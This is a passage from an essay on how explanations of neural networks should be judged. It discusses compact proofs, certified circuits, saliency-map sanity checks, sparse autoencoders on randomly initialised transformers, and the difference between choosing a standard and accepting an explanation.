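where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is the complexity of *E*. Suppose someone adds an exception to an explanation to deal with a few awkward cases. If the exception takes 10 bits to state and improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls by 7 and the exception should go. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such additions epicycles.) How well *E* fits the data is for the data to settle, but *k* requires a choice. An explanation with three parts that each take 40 bits to describe has fewer parts than one with five parts of 10 bits each, but its description is longer, at 120 bits instead of 50. The criterion also allows several winners, because two very different explanations can each be better than all their close neighbours.

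Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard a method called compact proofs as promising because it turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how accurate the network is. For example, if each input to the hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible combinations. Running them all would prove that the network never makes a mistake, but someone who understands the network can give a much shorter proof. Only the difference within each pair matters, so there are four cases, depending on whether each pair is equal. A wrong explanation wouldn't yield a valid short proof, however many people believed it. Researchers still have to choose between a tighter guarantee and a shorter proof, and nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks.

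### Stable circuits and useful circuits

Another proposal is to accept only explanations that don't depend on the accidents of one dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and delete each one with probability *p*. They run an ordinary search for a circuit on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a share *τ* of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. They prove that the decision would then stay the same after any *r* changes to the original examples, where

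*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

For *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95 this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers any single addition, removal or replacement. Raising *p* to 0.9 gives 5.7, so the guarantee covers five changes, but the search then has far fewer examples. Once someone has chosen the examples, the search method, *p* and *τ*, the theorem holds whatever anyone thinks of the circuit.

A stable result can still be wrong. A search method that ignored the examples and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. For one image classifier, certified circuits recognized 95 per cent of images with about a third of the components, while ordinary circuits recognized 83 per cent with 70 per cent of the components. But on a set of especially difficult images, the certified circuits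 recognized 94 per cent and the full network only 7 per cent. Such circuits may be useful, but they don't accurately describe what the network does if they succeed where it fails. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100 per cent.

Pragmatists question whether a network should have only one explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the single correct one. A neuron's firing can be a basic step in one explanation, while another explains the firing in terms of ion channels. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide up a network similarly depends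 on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

This is convincing for explanations at different levels, which don't compete. But the rival readings of the two neurons that hold a sum are at the same level, and they do compete. Suppose both inputs are 0 and someone sets the first neuron to 1. The output should become 1 if that neuron is OR and stay at 0 if it is AND. This difference matters to someone who plans to edit the network, though not to someone who only wants to predict its answers to ordinary inputs. Whatever the person's purpose, an experiment determines which reading is right, if either is.

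Williams and colleagues hold a view close to this, since they want to judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Whether a decomposition supports a given prediction doesn't depend on whether researchers accept it, so this kind of pragmatism doesn't support the idea that acceptance makes an explanation correct.

### Saliency maps and random weights

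Interpretability researchers have had to give up some popular explanations because of a test. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the score for the answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, discards negative signals at each step of that calculation and produces sharper pictures, which often clearly show the outline of a bird or a dog.

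Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This destroys the network's ability to recognize anything, so a map of what it relies on should change. The simple maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed much the same until the randomization reached the lowest layers, and they looked rather like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In the same year, other researchers explained this mathematically by arguing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

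People had found the maps convincing because they highlighted the bird. But if the map for a network that can't recognize birds also highlights the bird, the map can't be evidence of how the trained network recognizes it. An account based on acceptance has trouble describing this kind of mistake, since many researchers had accepted the maps as explanations.

Defenders of saliency methods replied in two ways. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results could come from the tasks rather than the methods. For instance, if the object is the only thing in the picture, two different networks may both have to rely on the same pixels. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower layers in place, so even a good map should change only partly. They also pointed out that meaningless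 noise passes the test easily.

These are good objections to using the randomization test to rank methods, and because noise can pass the test, passing it isn't sufficient. But they don't restore the original case for guided backpropagation. They are the right kind of objection, because Yona and Greenfeld, like Binder and colleagues, argued from what networks and maps do under controlled conditions, not from how many people used the methods.

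### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders later failed a similar test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each of a larger network's internal states as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers hope that each item, usually called a feature, stands for something a person can understand, such as legal language or a particular city. To check this on a large scale, they have a language model label each feature based on texts that activate it. A model then uses the label to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the feature's score is based on how often the predictions are right.

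Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the method has found anything the network learned.

A defender can say that the labels may still be true. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so a feature that responds to the word "Paris" may really be there. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to single tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks were often more abstract, a difference that the scores had missed. The test therefore gives reason to doubt the scores as evidence of learning, but much less reason to doubt every feature that a sparse autoencoder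 finds. To show that a trained network *uses* a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some features that are active in a sparse autoencoder have little effect on the output.

The method has another problem, which tests on random networks can't detect. When researchers lengthen the list of features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Some take this as a sign that the method hasn't yet found the true features, while Williams and colleagues think there may be no single true list to find. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by checking whether the network treats the narrower features differently. If it never does, the added distinctions make no difference to the network's behaviour.

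The right comparison for testing a claim depends on the content of the claim. Yavuz also studied a model that answered questions about capital cities, and found 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about a different capital also had almost no effect. The neurons provide a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and there was no evidence that they carry information about Paris in particular. The comparison with random neurons tests whether the 12 neurons matter, while the comparison with values from other questions tests whether they carry information about the question.

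### What experiments settle and what people choose

A standard for explaining neural networks combines matters that experiments can settle with matters that someone has to decide.

| Part of the standard | How to settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour to explain | Choice | Getting the name right, or reproducing all the output probabilities |
| The level of detail | Choice | Single neurons, whole layers or the steps of an algorithm |
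| The error to tolerate | Choice | Wrong in 10 or 20 per cent of cases |
| Whether the explanation predicts new interventions | Experiment | Setting one neuron to 1 and reading the output |
| Whether it does better than a suitable baseline | Experiment | The same method on a network with random weights |
| Whether rival explanations do as well | Experiment and search | Looking for a second circuit with a penalty for overlap |

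Making these choices is different from endorsing an explanation. The three-connection circuit picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Someone who tolerates errors in 20 per cent of cases can accept it as a rough account of the behaviour, while someone who tolerates only 10 per cent can't. They can still agree on everything about the network, including which requirement the circuit meets and which it fails. Even if the whole field endorsed the circuit, it would still be wrong 13.3 per cent of the time. An individual can also set the requirement without a community. If an engineer needs a model to be right 99 per cent of the time, the circuit will fail that requirement. Van Fraassen's relevance relation worked in much the same way, because a person's interests selected the question but didn't make an answer true.

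However, the choices can turn into endorsement if researchers make them after seeing the results. A team that tried several ways of scoring a circuit and reported the one on which its preferred explanation did best would be fitting the standard to the explanation. To guard against this, Mahale published the thresholds and wrote two versions of the abstract, one for each outcome, before running the experiment.

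If researchers all agreed to search attention heads in numerical order, their circuits would become more alike, but the similarity wouldn't be evidence about the network, because the numbering is arbitrary. Different methods can also agree without being right, since methods that share a mistaken assumption could converge on the same error. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates whether several methods converge on equivalent features from whether any of them has found the real ones. It also suggests replacing vague terms such as "meaningful" with testable properties, such as whether a feature responds to interventions and stays the same across different kinds of data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly offers a way to estimate whether two networks have the same explanation before anyone has explained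 either.

Researchers can reasonably ask what each choice is for. Reproducing all the output probabilities, and not just the right name, changes the question, so the answer may change too. The order of the attention heads isn't part of any question, so a claim that depends on it lacks support, even if the whole field uses the same convention.

Causal abstraction is nearly empty unless alignment maps are restricted to simple ones. This restriction isn't part of the question being asked, and no single experiment can establish it. Researchers' acceptance probably has the most influence here at present, although predictions about new inputs can still count against a map.

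Randomizing a network's weights was a fair test of guided backpropagation because the method's maps were supposed to show what a trained network relies on. The maps stayed nearly the same under randomization, and they would have done so whether or not researchers accepted the test. Someone who thinks that acceptance is what matters could reply that tests count as evidence only because researchers accept them, and that guided backpropagation lost its standing when the community decided that random weights were a fair comparison. The test wouldn't have changed anyone's mind if nobody had accepted it, but acceptance didn't make the comparison fair.

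Mahale proposes a rule for regulators under which analysts list all the settings that a competent person could defend and report what share of them leads to the same statement about the model. The regulator separately decides how large that share has to be. The most lenient requirement Mahale considered was 80 per cent, and the most common statement reached 41 per cent. A regulator could lower the requirement to 40 per cent and accept the filing, but more than a quarter of the defensible settings would still lead analysts to attribute the behaviour to the opposite end of the model.
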